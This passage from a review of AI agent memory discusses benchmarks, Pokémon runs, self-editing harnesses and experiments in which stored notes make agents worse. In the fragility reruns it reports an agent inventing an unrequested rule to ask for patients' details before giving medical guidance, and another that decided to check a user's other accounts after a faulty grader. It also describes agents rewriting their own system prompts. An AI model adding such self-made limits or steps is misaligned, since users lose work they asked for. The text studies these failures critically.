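Instructions could also make memory less useful. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 benefited from memory when Anthropic told them only that the folder existed, but both lost most of the gain when it told them to record only failures. This fits how the task is scored. If an agent takes eight queries to find out how the database stores dates and then answers correctly, it writes nothing under the failures-only rule, so a later session has to repeat those queries. IBM's agents had likewise drawn most of their lessons from successes.

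### Why the two sets of results differ

CL-Bench's best average was 25.4%, while the three newer models in Anthropic's run all gained more than 50%. Much of the difference comes from the choice of task. All 12 systems in the June tests gained on the database questions, and Claude Code already achieved 44% on them. Anthropic's run included neither poker nor the disease studies, where memory often made results worse, so it doesn't show that newer models have overcome those problems.

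The change is much larger for written notes alone. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad achieved 11% in June, compared with 53% to 59% for the newer models with a memory folder. Both the models and the harness changed between these tests. The notepad put the model's notes into its context window at every step, while the folder let the model organise files and decide which ones to open. The set-up can matter a great deal even with the same model, as Sonnet 4.6's response to one extra instruction shows. To separate the two causes, someone would have to run Opus 5.5 with the June notepad, and Sonnet 4.6 with Anthropic's folder and no extra instruction.

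Anthropic was also testing its own models with its own memory product, and it could choose which task to present. The gains are probably too large for this to explain all of them, but they are little evidence of how much memory would help other companies' agents or help with other kinds of work.

The gain from memory can also shrink as agents improve. Opus 5.5 scored higher than Opus 5 both with and without memory, but its gain was 0.183, compared with about 0.26 for Opus 5. Even without memory, Opus 5.5 scored higher than Claude Code did with memory in June. A stronger model needs fewer queries to work out an unfamiliar database, so notes save it less work.

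Normalising corrects for part of this effect, but the result depends on the maximum score used. CL-Bench sets the maximum at 1, which requires answering every question correctly without running any queries. An agent can hardly count the verified purchases in a database without a query, so a realistic maximum is nearer 0.93. With that maximum, the normalised gains become 66% for Opus 5.5 and about 69% for Opus 5, and most of the apparent decline disappears.

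Normalised gain becomes very sensitive to small changes when scores are close to the maximum. If an agent scores 0.90 without memory, raising its stateful score from 0.92 to 0.94 doubles the normalised gain from 20% to 40%. The stateful score is therefore a better guide to what an agent can do at work, while gain better shows how much of that depends on its memory.

### Puzzles that keep coming back

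Continual-ARC tests whether an agent can recall an old lesson and whether old lessons help with new problems. The main version uses the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. An agent gets 25 kinds of puzzle, eight times each, with a new grid every time. The gap before a kind returns ranges from a few puzzles to 141. Lenton and colleagues, who ran the study, work at Unify, a company that builds agent systems, but the three agent harnesses they used come from elsewhere.

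At first the agent sees only the grid it has to transform. It can ask for up to eight demonstrations of the rule and give up to eight wrong answers, and it loses one point for each. It loses 16 points if it fails to solve the puzzle. An agent that remembers the rule can answer at once without losing any points.

After these 200 puzzles, the researchers freeze the agent's memory and give it two tests of 100 puzzles each. One has new grids of the 25 familiar kinds, and the other has kinds of puzzle that the agent has never met. They compare the agent's spending, U, with the spending U₀ of an identical agent whose memory they wipe before every puzzle:

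share saved = (U₀ − U) / U₀

Two simpler systems serve as baselines. One stores every demonstration the model has paid for and shows it again for free. The other has the model write a program for each kind of puzzle, saves the program if it reproduces the demonstrations, and runs it the next time that kind appears. The table gives the share saved with two small models, GLM-5.3 Flash and Qwen3.5-9B. Prime-agent is one of the three harnesses.

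| System | Model | Familiar kinds | Unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored demonstrations | GLM | 44% | −2% |
| One program per kind | GLM | 81% | 5% |
| Prime-agent as released | GLM | 25% | 0% |
| Prime-agent with detailed instructions | GLM | 74% | 7% |
| Stored demonstrations | Qwen | 37% | −1% |
| Prime-agent as released | Qwen | −1% | −1% |
| Prime-agent, trained weights | Qwen | 57% | 29% |

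On familiar kinds of puzzle, the released harness saved less than a system that only kept old demonstrations. Lorica cited the case of Prime-agent with GLM, which had stored a rule for every kind of puzzle but received the right one only 40 of the 154 times a kind of puzzle came back.

GPT-6 Luna's agents failed in other ways. In the prime-agent harness, an entry was available to later sessions only if the agent marked it as global. The instructions explained this, but the agent never did it. The hermes-agent harness loaded its notes every time, but they contained general advice that saved nothing. In the openclaw harness, an earlier correct answer never reached a later session.

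Lenton and colleagues then told the agents to write a program for each kind of puzzle, check it against the demonstrations, save it and reuse it. Savings on familiar kinds of puzzle rose to 74% with GLM and to between 62% and 72% with GPT-6 Luna in all three harnesses. A vaguer request to save anything useful helped much less. With GLM, savings were 26%, about the same as with no request, and with GPT-6 Luna the request clearly helped in only one of the three harnesses.

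This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that strong models need little guidance. The database task may be easier in this respect, since the queries make clear which facts are worth saving. Anthropic's agents also had an ordinary folder of files, which is simpler to use than a store with hidden rules about what carries over.

Detailed instructions didn't help Qwen, which saved 3%, too little to distinguish from zero. When GLM wrote the notes and both models had the instructions, Qwen saved 34%. So a weak model may be able to use good notes that it couldn't have written itself.

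### Transfer to unseen puzzles

The test on unseen kinds is close to a direct test of compounding, because an agent that had learned how to learn would need fewer demonstrations to work out a new rule. The researchers could not distinguish the reduction in demonstrations from zero for any system that relied on notes or saved programs, even when GLM had solved 98% of the original sequence and written all the notes.

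The puzzles share operations that an agent could reuse. A set of 160 basic operations, such as filling cells and shifting objects, is enough to build the rules of all 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, and 53 of these operations appear in ten or more of the puzzle generators. But the agents saved whole programs, descriptions of single puzzles or general advice. A program that solves one kind of puzzle is of little use for another unless the agent can take it apart. ArcMemo, a system by Ho and colleagues, stores the parts separately and did help on new puzzles, but its concepts came from human-written solutions.

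Changing Qwen's weights did produce transfer. Lenton and colleagues trained Qwen to imitate GLM's moves in situations that Qwen itself had reached, and it then saved 29% on unseen kinds of puzzle. Some of this saving came from learning to operate the harness. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles in prime-agent and 31 in a simple question-and-answer loop, so the harness was limiting its performance. After training, it solved between 47 and 52, more than in either setting before, so it must have learned something about the puzzles as well. Training on the work of two users, with 50 kinds of puzzle between them, raised the saving to 40%, but doubling the number of users again added nothing.

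The trained model had a stronger teacher, so its result doesn't show that an agent can improve its own weights through experience. The comparison with notes is still fair, because notes from the same teacher produced no measurable transfer.

These results cover small models on the easiest of the benchmark's three sets of puzzles, in one fixed order. Some of prime-agent's built-in skills also failed to load during the runs. Stronger models might write notes that apply more widely, or use their notes better. But the test was easier than ordinary work in one respect, because every puzzle carried a label identifying its kind. An accountant's agent has to recognise without a label that this month's missing payment is the same problem as last year's.

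## Long runs of game play and knowledge building

The sequences in Continual-ARC and CL-Bench have at most 200 problems. An agent that stays with one project may take thousands of steps, during which its files can pile up, go out of date and accumulate mistakes. A few experiments have followed a single memory store for that long, in video games and in large document collections.

### Two models' notes on Pokémon Red

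In the video game Pokémon Red, players train creatures to fight and can win eight badges by beating gym leaders. Finishing the game takes far more steps than fit in a context window. For its article on memory, Anthropic gave each model a folder it could read and write during play, and compared Sonnet 3.7 with the much newer Fable 5 after about 10,000 steps. Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge, while Fable 5 had written ten files and won four.

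Sonnet 3.7 treated everything as possibly useful and made a separate file for every battle, every item it picked up and every character it met. The game keeps changing, so a list of the player's items is wrong as soon as the player uses one. As the store grew, the agent spent more time on its files and less on the game. At around step 10,000, it started its fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps, according to 机器之心, it created six files, deleted nine and did not move in the game.

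As memory files accumulate, checking them can take up much of an agent's time. If each file needs one step of checking per thousand steps, 10 files take up 1% of the agent's time and 413 files take up about 41%. If the agent skips the checks, it may act on outdated information.

Fable 5 saved plans, strategies and tested rules, which would disappear unless it wrote them down. It left out information the screen would show it again, such as the player's money and position. Lorica concludes that agents should store what is hard to rediscover. Fable 5's top-level file held its current goal, plans for coming gym battles and its own rules for using the memory. One folder held directions for each route, and another held what it had worked out about the game's mechanics.

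Even this small store contained at least one doubtful rule. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, Fable 5 changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded. It then wrote a rule to change the timing whenever more than three attempts fail in a row. But the success may have been luck. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance regardless of timing, seven failures in a row happen about 6% of the time, and the eighth attempt still works one time in three.

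The comparison can't show how many of Fable 5's extra badges came from better notes, because the model changed along with the memory. A newer model probably also reads the screen and plans its battles better. To separate these effects, Anthropic could give Sonnet 3.7 the ten files that Fable 5 wrote, or regularly wipe Fable 5's folder.

Results also vary between runs of the same model. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* describes a livestream on which Sonnet 3.7 won two badges on its second attempt, one more than in Anthropic's comparison. The attempts may have differed in length and software, so this difference only roughly indicates how much results vary by chance. A gap of three badges is larger than that, and Opus 5.5, which also kept a small set of notes and revised them as it played, finished the game. But one run per model is too few to estimate the size of the difference.

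### How a wrong note about Mount Moon misled the agent

Mount Moon is a cave system that the player enters from the west and leaves to the east. A player who drops off a ledge near the entrance lands back on the road to the mountain and can't climb up again. In one of Anthropic's runs, the agent used a nearby Pokémon Center, a building where players heal their creatures, as its landmark, so whether it avoided the ledge depended on which side of the mountain it thought the building was on.

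The agent wrongly noted that the Pokémon Center was on the east side. When it next left the building, it relied on that note to conclude that the mountain was behind it, and incorrectly marked Mount Moon as finished.

A few steps later the agent dropped off the ledge and landed on the earlier road. This should have counted against the note, because a player who had crossed the mountain would not have ended up there. But the agent's navigation tool didn't show the drop, and the agent decided that it had walked too far west. That explanation fit the note, so the agent kept the note.

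Anthropic then ran a consolidation pass, called dreaming, on the folder that contained the error. The agent compared its notes with its session transcripts, found that they differed about the Pokémon Center, and rewrote the note. With the corrected notes, it walked straight back to Mount Moon and then reached Cerulean City, on the far side.

With the uncorrected notes, the agent ended up on the earlier road three times. After the third, it proposed stopping because it was going in circles, but the experiment's automatic reply told it to continue. It retreated to Pewter City, the town before the mountain, to heal and buy supplies, and had still not reached Cerulean City when the run ended.

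This is a better comparison than the one between Sonnet 3.7 and Fable 5, because both runs used the same model with different notes. But there was only one run with each set of notes. If the correction made no difference and each run had an even chance of reaching Cerulean City, the corrected run would succeed and the other fail a quarter of the time. The transcripts make chance a less likely explanation, because they link the agent's wrong turns to the note. Anthropic also chose a folder it knew contained an error. The experiment doesn't show how often dreaming finds errors that nobody has pointed out, or how often it replaces a correct note with a wrong one.

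Dreaming can correct a note only if the transcripts contain evidence against it. The transcripts recorded where the agent had walked, which was enough to locate the Pokémon Center. They would be less useful for checking the rule about catching Magikarp, because they show seven failures, a change of timing and then a success, which fits the rule. To test that rule, the agent would have to go back and throw more balls.

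### Sleep-time compute

The idea of putting a model's idle time to use comes from Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, a paper from the company Letta and UC Berkeley. A model usually receives the background material and the question together, and works everything out while the user waits. Lin and colleagues had the model study the background before the question arrived:

S(c) → c′

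T(q, c′) → a

In the offline step S, the model rewrites the background c as c′, adding conclusions that might be useful later. In the answering step T, it uses c′ to answer the question q. If the background describes a bakery that made 240 loaves and sold a third of them before noon, the model can calculate in advance that the bakery sold 80 and had 160 left.

With this preparation, models needed about a fifth as much computation after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy on two sets of maths problems. The saving grows when several questions share the same background. Lin and colleagues counted each token produced while the user waits as ten produced offline. Suppose preparation takes 20,000 tokens and each answer takes 1,000. A single question then takes 20,000 + 10 × 1,000 = 30,000 units, while ten questions take 12,000 units each. That is 2.5 times less per question, which matches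 the largest saving in their experiment.

Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background. More preparation was not always better, since five parallel sets of prepared conclusions generally gave better results than ten. When the model could use a lot of computation to answer, it did slightly better without preparation on one set of problems, perhaps because the prepared text included distracting conclusions. Sonnet 3.7's memory folder had the same weakness on a much larger scale.

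Anthropic's dreaming applies the idea to an agent's own past and adds the check against the transcripts. Both names come from human sleep, but *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* points out that no experiment has shown that agents remember the way a brain does.

### A wiki built from 350,000 files

Dreaming can also build a new wiki, a set of linked pages on different subjects, from existing documents. Anthropic did this with about 350,000 internal files, totaling 420 million tokens, from Stainless, a software company it had bought in May 2026. Over 128 sessions, agents running Opus 5 explored the files, wrote the pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the original files. Each session continued from the last, and a shared log kept the agents from interfering with one another.

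Anthropic tested the wiki with 25 questions about the company and measured the share of grading criteria that the answers met.

| What the agent could use | After 2 sessions | After 128 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki only | 13% | 48% |
| Wiki and search | 54% | 61% |
| Search only | 53% | 53% |

With the wiki alone, the share of criteria that the agent missed fell from 87% to 52%. Going from 2 sessions to 128 takes six doublings, and

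(52 / 87)^(1/6) ≈ 0.92

so each doubling left about 92% of the misses. On Wright's 80% curve, it would have left 80%. At the wiki's rate, halving the remaining misses would take about eight more doublings, or more than 30,000 sessions.

But the first and last scores alone don't show how the score changed in between. It could also have risen by the same 5.8 points with every doubling, or it could have reached its limit by the last session. These possibilities are all consistent with the sessions that Anthropic ran, but they imply different scores in later sessions.

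| Pattern | Score after 256 sessions | Score after 8,192 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling leaves 92% of the misses | 52% | 69% |
| Each doubling adds 5.8 points | 54% | 83% |
| No gain after session 128 | 48% | 48% |

The rise need not involve compounding either. The agents were reading a fixed collection of files, and a wiki that covers more of the collection can answer more questions even if the agents never get better at writing it. To test for compounding, Anthropic could check whether agents learn more from unread files when given a late version of the wiki than when given an early one.

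When the agent could also search the files, the growth of the wiki added 7 points instead of 35, so most of what the wiki contributed was information the agent could have found by searching. The finished wiki still put the agent 8 points ahead of search alone, though a gap of that size is uncertain with only 25 questions. It also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. If each of the 128 sessions spent building the wiki used a million tokens, the agent would have to answer 6,400 questions before the wiki saved as many tokens as it took to build. A company with thousands of employees might ask that many in a few weeks, but a small team might never reach that number, and the files would keep changing in the meantime.

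### Legal documents and a shared table

Anthropic also tried wikis on legal work, using company documents and tasks from a benchmark called Harvey LAB. On 24 questions about mergers, the agent scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. More than half the questions required information from several files, and many needed judgement or arithmetic. A wiki page that already combines the relevant facts saves the agent from assembling them for every question. On a task where most of the answers could each be found in a single file, the wiki gave no clear advantage.

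The agents turned one set of ten documents, totaling 115 kilobytes, into a 68-page wiki of 203 kilobytes, which would have taken longer to read than the originals. They had copied and expanded the material without condensing it.

Condensing went wrong in another task, where the agent had to write a memo about a company acquisition from a set of contracts. Anthropic checked the memo for 57 facts. Several agents had built the wiki at the same time, all writing the contract terms into one shared table. They overwrote one another's entries, summarised terms badly and left some out. The memo contained only 41 of the 57 facts, or 72%.

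Anthropic then had Claude examine the failures, propose changes to the instructions for building the wiki, and build it again. Claude worked out that the contract terms mattered most. The new instructions gave each contract its own page and had a single agent write that page, quoting the terms word for word. The memo's coverage improved. Keeping the details separate preserved them, as it did in ACE's itemised playbooks.

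The new instructions are a more interesting result than the better memo, because improvements in how Claude gathers knowledge could build on each other. But Claude learned the instructions from its failures on the same memo that then improved. Testing them on contracts that played no part in the revision would show whether they work more widely. A page for each document may not help with the merger questions above.

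### An agent that edits its own harness

In Continual Harness, the agent revises more than its notes. The system grew out of Gemini Plays Pokémon, a project in which Google's Gemini finished Pokémon Blue and two other versions of the game. According to a 2026 post on *Continual Harness* by milkkarten, people edited the project's harness at first, but the model was doing much of the editing itself by the time it reached Pokémon Crystal. It named its strategies, wrote truth tables for puzzles and turned tricks it discovered into reusable routines.

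Karten's *Continual Harness* automates this process with a system that can edit four of its parts during a run. The system prompt holds the current strategy, the memory holds facts and possible rules, the skills are short Python programs, and the subagents handle specialised jobs in their own contexts. At regular intervals, a separate model call, the Refiner, rereads the record of recent play and updates all four without restarting the game. On Pokémon Red and Emerald, the system started with no memory or special tools and reached early and middle stages of the games about as efficiently as a hand-built harness.

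Karten's team then tried it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score compares how many actions the agent and first-time human players take on each level. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as those players did.

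For these games, each memory entry has a confidence rating from 1, an untested guess, to 5, a rule the agent has confirmed repeatedly. A low rating on the note about the Pokémon Center might have led the other agent to doubt it after the first fall. The Refiner also runs whenever the agent finishes a level or loses a game. If the agent has worked out how a puzzle's pieces move, it can save a program that plans the moves and run it on the next level.

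Across 25 games, 62% of the agent's actions came from saved skills. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Continual Harness scored 20.54% and cost $774. Hermes, another harness that can save skills, scored 8.25% with the same model and cost $5,674. Of Hermes's 18,717 tool calls, only about 13 (0.07%) saved a skill or a memory, and it repeatedly discarded useful programs it had written.

Some of the difference in cost comes from the rules for ending a game. Continual Harness stopped once it had used more than five times as many actions on a level as a person, while Hermes could continue for up to 10,000 actions. The same rule affects another comparison in Karten's report. On the levels they completed, Continual Harness used 1.48 times as many actions as people and Hermes used 15.3 times as many, but the cutoff meant that Continual Harness could hardly have averaged more than five. The cutoff doesn't explain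 Continual Harness's higher score, since stopping early can only forfeit points. Hermes completed more levels, 70 against 64, but earned little for those levels because it took so many actions.

On its best games, Continual Harness explored for a few levels and then cleared the later ones with nearly full scores. Compounding could explain that pattern, but so could a single discovery, because the levels of a game share most of their rules and learning how the pieces move makes every later level easier. Karten credits the saved skills and the Refiner with most of the gain, based on what the agent did in successful runs. The team played each game once. Repeating the games with the Refiner switched off, and then with the skills switched off, would measure what each contributed.

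Other harnesses soon reached much higher scores, mostly with stronger models. NVIDIA (2026) raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by changing the system around it. This is strong evidence that the harness matters, but a harness does much more than keep notes. Strands Agents got Opus 5 through every level with a text file of the current board, a growing log of the game, and ordinary tools for searching files and running scripts, so a strong model evidently doesn't need an elaborate memory design for these games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that kept careful files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56 with an open model on limited hardware. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many choices, including how the team trained and compressed the model.

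Karten, Zhang and Thomas report in *Prime Agent* that prime-agent, the successor to Continual Harness, reached 95.5% with Opus 5. The same harness did poorly in Continual-ARC when it had to recall old puzzles without detailed instructions. The two tests used different models, but they also placed different demands on memory, since an agent can learn a game without notes from an earlier session.

The successor also has more safeguards for rewriting itself. Continual Harness lets the Refiner change the system prompt, where a mistake affects everything an agent does afterwards. According to its technical paper, *Prime Agent* (2026), the successor keeps its base prompt fixed and adds the agent's notes separately. It records the reason for each edit and can restore an earlier version if the edit turns out badly.

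Even a successful edit may help only on the games used to develop it. Researchers from Amazon, TU Dresden and Universität Hannover had language models improve harnesses on one group of ARC-AGI-3 games, then tested the harnesses on games not used in that process. According to EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games*, the study covered 2,025 evaluations. Scores rose on the practice games, but the average gain on the others was 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.4 to 7.4 points.

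## Experiments in which memory makes agents worse

In CL-Bench, memory lowered several systems' scores at poker and in the disease studies, even though the designers had chosen tasks on which experience should help. Other researchers have deliberately looked for this kind of harm and its cause. Memory can fail when an agent writes down a false lesson, retrieves a note that doesn't fit the task, or keeps a note that is no longer true.

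### How one wrong rule can outweigh ten correct ones

The damage a note does depends on how often the agent reads it. Suppose the accounting agent does 100 jobs a year and has ten correct rules, each on its own page. Each rule applies to five jobs a year and saves six minutes each time, so together they save

10 × 5 × 6 = 300 minutes

The short text that the harness loads at the start of every session contains one wrong rule: "Amounts on the bank statement already include fees." Fees matter in 30 of the 100 jobs. The agent follows the rule in 20 of them, and a colleague needs 30 minutes to find and fix each mistake, which costs

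20 × 30 = 600 minutes

The memory therefore wastes five more hours a year than it saves, although ten of its eleven rules are correct. If the wrong rule were on a page that the agent opened for only two of those jobs, it would waste at most an hour, and the memory would still save four hours overall.

### Errors that survive deletion

A wrong rule can also come back after someone deletes it. Suppose the agent decides in March that foreign payments belong to the next working day, and stores this as a rule. In April it moves twelve payments by a day, and the transcript records the moves. In May a colleague deletes the rule. When the agent next reviews its transcripts for lessons, it finds the twelve moved payments in a job it completed and may infer the same rule again.

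*More Memory, Worse Agents* calls this error reproduction and breaks the risk into three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the records behind a new rule include one made under a flawed rule. Let α be the chance that the new rule is then flawed too, and η the chance that the system stores it. The chance that all three happen is

q · α · η

If q is 50%, α is 40% and η is 90%, the result is 18%, so ten new rules would include about two errors of this kind. Whether errors accumulate also depends on how fast the system removes them.

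The evidence that agents reproduce errors in this way is only suggestive. The researchers flagged a stored rule if tasks that used it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings they examined, rules derived from records of tasks that used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern. If the agent retrieves certain rules mainly for hard tasks, both those rules and the ones it derives from them will look harmful even if they didn't cause the failures.

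The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the raw records and discards every rule after one use. Before a task, the agent chooses one of four ways to use its records. It can read them directly, or it can have the model extract useful actions from successes, a plan from successes, or warnings from failures. It chooses mainly by what worked on up to ten similar past tasks, with a small penalty for options that need an extra model call. In a constructed example, an agent has to heat an egg. Its records include a failed attempt to heat a tomato it had not picked up, so it writes a warning to hold the object first. After the task, it deletes the warning and keeps the record of what it did.

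The researchers tested this design with three models on text simulations of household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory, after which they froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. The table shows the final results averaged over all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| What the agent kept | Tasks solved | Model calls per task |
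|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% | not reported |
| Rules | 49.0% | 10.2 |
| Rules and records | 49.3% | 9.5 |
| Records | 53.5% | 9.5 |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 59.9% | 9.3 |

Stored rules did better than no memory in all nine combinations, so "worse" in the paper's title mostly means worse than keeping records alone. Some agents, however, did worse with memory than without it. The largest drop came with ExpeL, an older method that turns experience into general rules. Llama-4-Scout solved 29.3% of the household tasks without memory and only 7.2% with ExpeL.

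Anti-Persistence made slightly fewer model calls than the other designs, but this count doesn't account for the length of each call. An agent that reads five full records may process much more text than one that reads a few short rules. A low count can also result from giving up early. With Llama-4-Scout on the science tasks, the agent that kept both rules and records averaged 1.15 calls per task and solved 7.2% of the tasks.

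In a more direct comparison, agents wrote guidance for each task and then either discarded it or stored it for later. Llama-4-Scout solved 54.7% of the household tasks when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. For a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Both models also did better on the shopping tasks when they discarded the guidance. Stored guidance can hurt performance even without error reproduction, because guidance that was right for one task can be wrong for the next.

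Checking the rules before storing them gave mixed results. On the shopping tasks, Qwen's success rate with a rules-only memory rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 vetted new rules. But adding a fixed set of vetted rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

These findings seem to conflict with IBM's, in which stored guidelines raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score on AppWorld by 9.5 points. The kind of work may explain the difference. AppWorld's apps behave the same way in every task, so a rule about them remains useful, while a plan for heating an egg may not suit the next household job. In the household tests, performance suffers because the agent writes rules that are too general and memory carries them into later tasks.

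### Repeated runs, task order and vague tasks

The notes an agent writes after its first few tasks can affect everything it does later, so early luck can shape a whole run. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* by rerunning two published methods, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. ReasoningBank stores short pieces of advice. Agent Workflow Memory stores step-by-step procedures from successful tasks and gives the agent all of them every time. Ye and colleagues ran each method three times in the usual task order and three times in each of two random orders.

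| Benchmark and order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, usual order | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| WebArena, first shuffle | 54.8% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, second shuffle | 54.8% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, usual order | 54.9% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| VisualWebArena, first shuffle | 54.9% | 52.4% | 56.0% |
| VisualWebArena, second shuffle | 54.9% | 52.9% | 56.4% |

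The agent without memory scores the same in every order because it treats each task separately. On WebArena, both memory methods fell four to six points below that score when the order changed. On VisualWebArena, where tasks also involve images, ReasoningBank stayed slightly ahead in every order.

WebArena's usual order tends to put easy tasks first. In two groups of tasks that Ye and colleagues plotted, the success rate of the agent without memory started at about 75% and fell below 40% after task 150. An agent that starts with easy tasks can store successful procedures in its memory before it meets the hard ones. In a random order, it fails more often early on and may draw wrong lessons from those failures.

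Memory also made results less predictable. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Across both methods and all three benchmarks, the gap grew in 17 of 24 comparisons. However, three runs give only a rough estimate of variability, and the pattern was weaker with other models. With Gemini-2.5-Pro, ReasoningBank widened the gap in only five of 12 comparisons.

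Neither of the two published WebArena gains held up in all of these checks. Agent Workflow Memory originally raised success from 32.7% to 36.3%, but produced no gain in the rerun. ReasoningBank originally raised success with Gemini-2.5-Pro by 7.2 points, from 46.7% to 53.9%. With the same model but different agent software, Ye and colleagues found a gain of about two points in the usual order and a loss of one point in a shuffled order. With GPT-5-mini, six runs in the usual order gave a gain of 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

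A third method, which let the agent organise its own memory files, also failed to help on a benchmark of office tasks. Success fell from 24.5% to 22.3% with gpt-oss-120b and from 30.5% to 29.7% with GPT-5.4-mini. Three methods are too few to estimate what share of published gains would survive. ACE's 17-point gain on AppWorld is probably too large to come from chance differences between runs, but it might not hold if the tasks came in a different order.

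In the reruns, the model that wrote the notes was told whether each task had succeeded, an advantage it would often lack in real use. It still drew many wrong lessons. One task on a shopping site read, "I have jaw bruxism problem, show me something that could alleviate the problem." The expected answer was a page selling a mouth guard. The agent gave dental advice without opening the shop, failed, and wrote a note about asking for a patient's details before giving medical guidance. In another case, the agent correctly reported spending of $0.00, but a faulty grader accepted only "0". The agent then wrote a note suggesting that it check the user's other accounts.

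Other notes recommended using an API, which lets programs use a service directly, but the agent could only operate a web browser. Ye and colleagues tried to prevent such notes by giving the note writer the grading criteria, reports of failed clicks and clearer instructions. With these changes, ReasoningBank's score in the first shuffled order rose from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the score without memory. Clearer instructions do not always help, since Anthropic's instruction to record only failures removed most of the benefit of memory.

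These faults arise when the agent writes its notes. Keeping whole records avoids some of them, because the agent does not have to decide in advance what a success or failure means. On SCUBA, a benchmark of customer-management work, the agent solved 29.7% of tasks without memory, 31.1% with ReasoningBank and 33.2% with Synapse, a method that gives the agent records of earlier tasks. These scores fit the results for Anti-Persistence, but they come from a single benchmark.

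### Notes that do not fit the task

A retrieved note can make an agent worse even if it contains no false statement. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post about the Continual-ARC puzzles, reports results for the hermes-agent harness with its notes loaded. When a familiar kind of puzzle returned, the agent solved 52% if the notes named it and 81% if they did not. It used 72.7% of its allowance of hints and wrong answers in the first case and 37.8% in the second.

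The agent may have written more notes about the kinds of puzzle it found hard, which would make the notes look harmful even if they had no effect. But at the lowest effort setting, the agent also ran code less often with memory, 2.7 times per puzzle compared with 15.4 times without. Reading advice may have replaced some of the work needed to solve the puzzle.

Agents can also apply a lesson from one task too broadly. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares research agents that keep their work between tasks with agents that start again each time. Keeping the work helped most when time or computing power was short, and the agents that started again partly caught up when they had more of these resources. But some agents used an earlier lesson to narrow their search in a way that did not suit the new problem. The lesson was worth keeping, but the agents needed to check whether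 it applied before using it.

### When the facts change

An agent can keep following notes that have gone out of date. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TEPA* with sequences of 160 tasks in which a hidden rule determined which tool would work. The memory recorded which tools had worked for each kind of task, and the rule changed without warning partway through the sequence.

The notes were useful while the rule stayed the same. The table shows how often each system succeeded after the rule had fully reversed.

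| What happens to old notes | Success after the reversal |
|---|---|
| The system has no memory | 31% |
| It keeps every note | 21% |
| It replaces a note after a new success | 21% |
| It clears its whole memory after failures | 80% |
| It clears its whole memory when told of the change | 81% |
| It retires only the contradicted notes (TEPA) | 95% |

Replacing notes did not help because the system saved a tool only after it had worked. The old note kept directing the system to the old tool, so it had little chance to find another tool that worked and save that instead. Clearing everything solved that problem, but the system then had to start over.

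TEPA keeps count of the evidence for and against each note. Its estimate that a note is still valid is

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

where s is the number of observations that support the note and f the number that contradict it. TEPA retires a note if it has at least five observations and the estimate falls below 0.3. By that test, a note with ten supporting observations would need 25 contradictions, which is far too slow. TEPA therefore also checks recent outcomes, and once there are at least three, it retires the note if fewer than 34% of them were successes. Most of the remaining failures came in the first few tasks after the change, before enough evidence had built up.

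Retired notes go into an archive that the system does not search during ordinary work. People can inspect the archive, and an old note can return to use if the facts change back. Because TEPA retires notes one at a time, a change in one tool does not remove its notes about another.

Zhou and colleagues also derive a condition under which memory does more harm than good:

ξ · η > b

Here ξ is the chance of retrieving an outdated note, η is the chance of following it, and b is the benefit from notes that are still correct. If an agent retrieves an outdated note in 60% of tasks and follows it half the time, it loses 30 percentage points. Its correct notes have to add at least that much to offset that loss.

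The main tests used a simple program with fixed rules instead of a language model, which isolates the effect of memory. But a language model might notice that a tool keeps failing and try another, or it might explain the failure away, as the Pokémon agent did with its wrong note about Mount Moon.

Zhou and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, to answer questions about facts that had changed. The model answered 58% correctly when the memory kept every fact and 89% with TEPA. Overwriting old facts also gave 89%, because the test stated each new fact outright. TEPA depends on recognising that two notes concern the same thing. Its accuracy fell to 4% on questions that required several linked facts, and to zero on simple questions with a very long history.

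In another test, users' preferences changed. After the preferences had fully reversed, the system that kept everything in memory succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 84% without memory and 87% with a version of TEPA that tries out new notes before relying on them. Retiring old notes prevented the harm in this test, but over the whole sequence that version of TEPA showed no significant advantage over having no memory.

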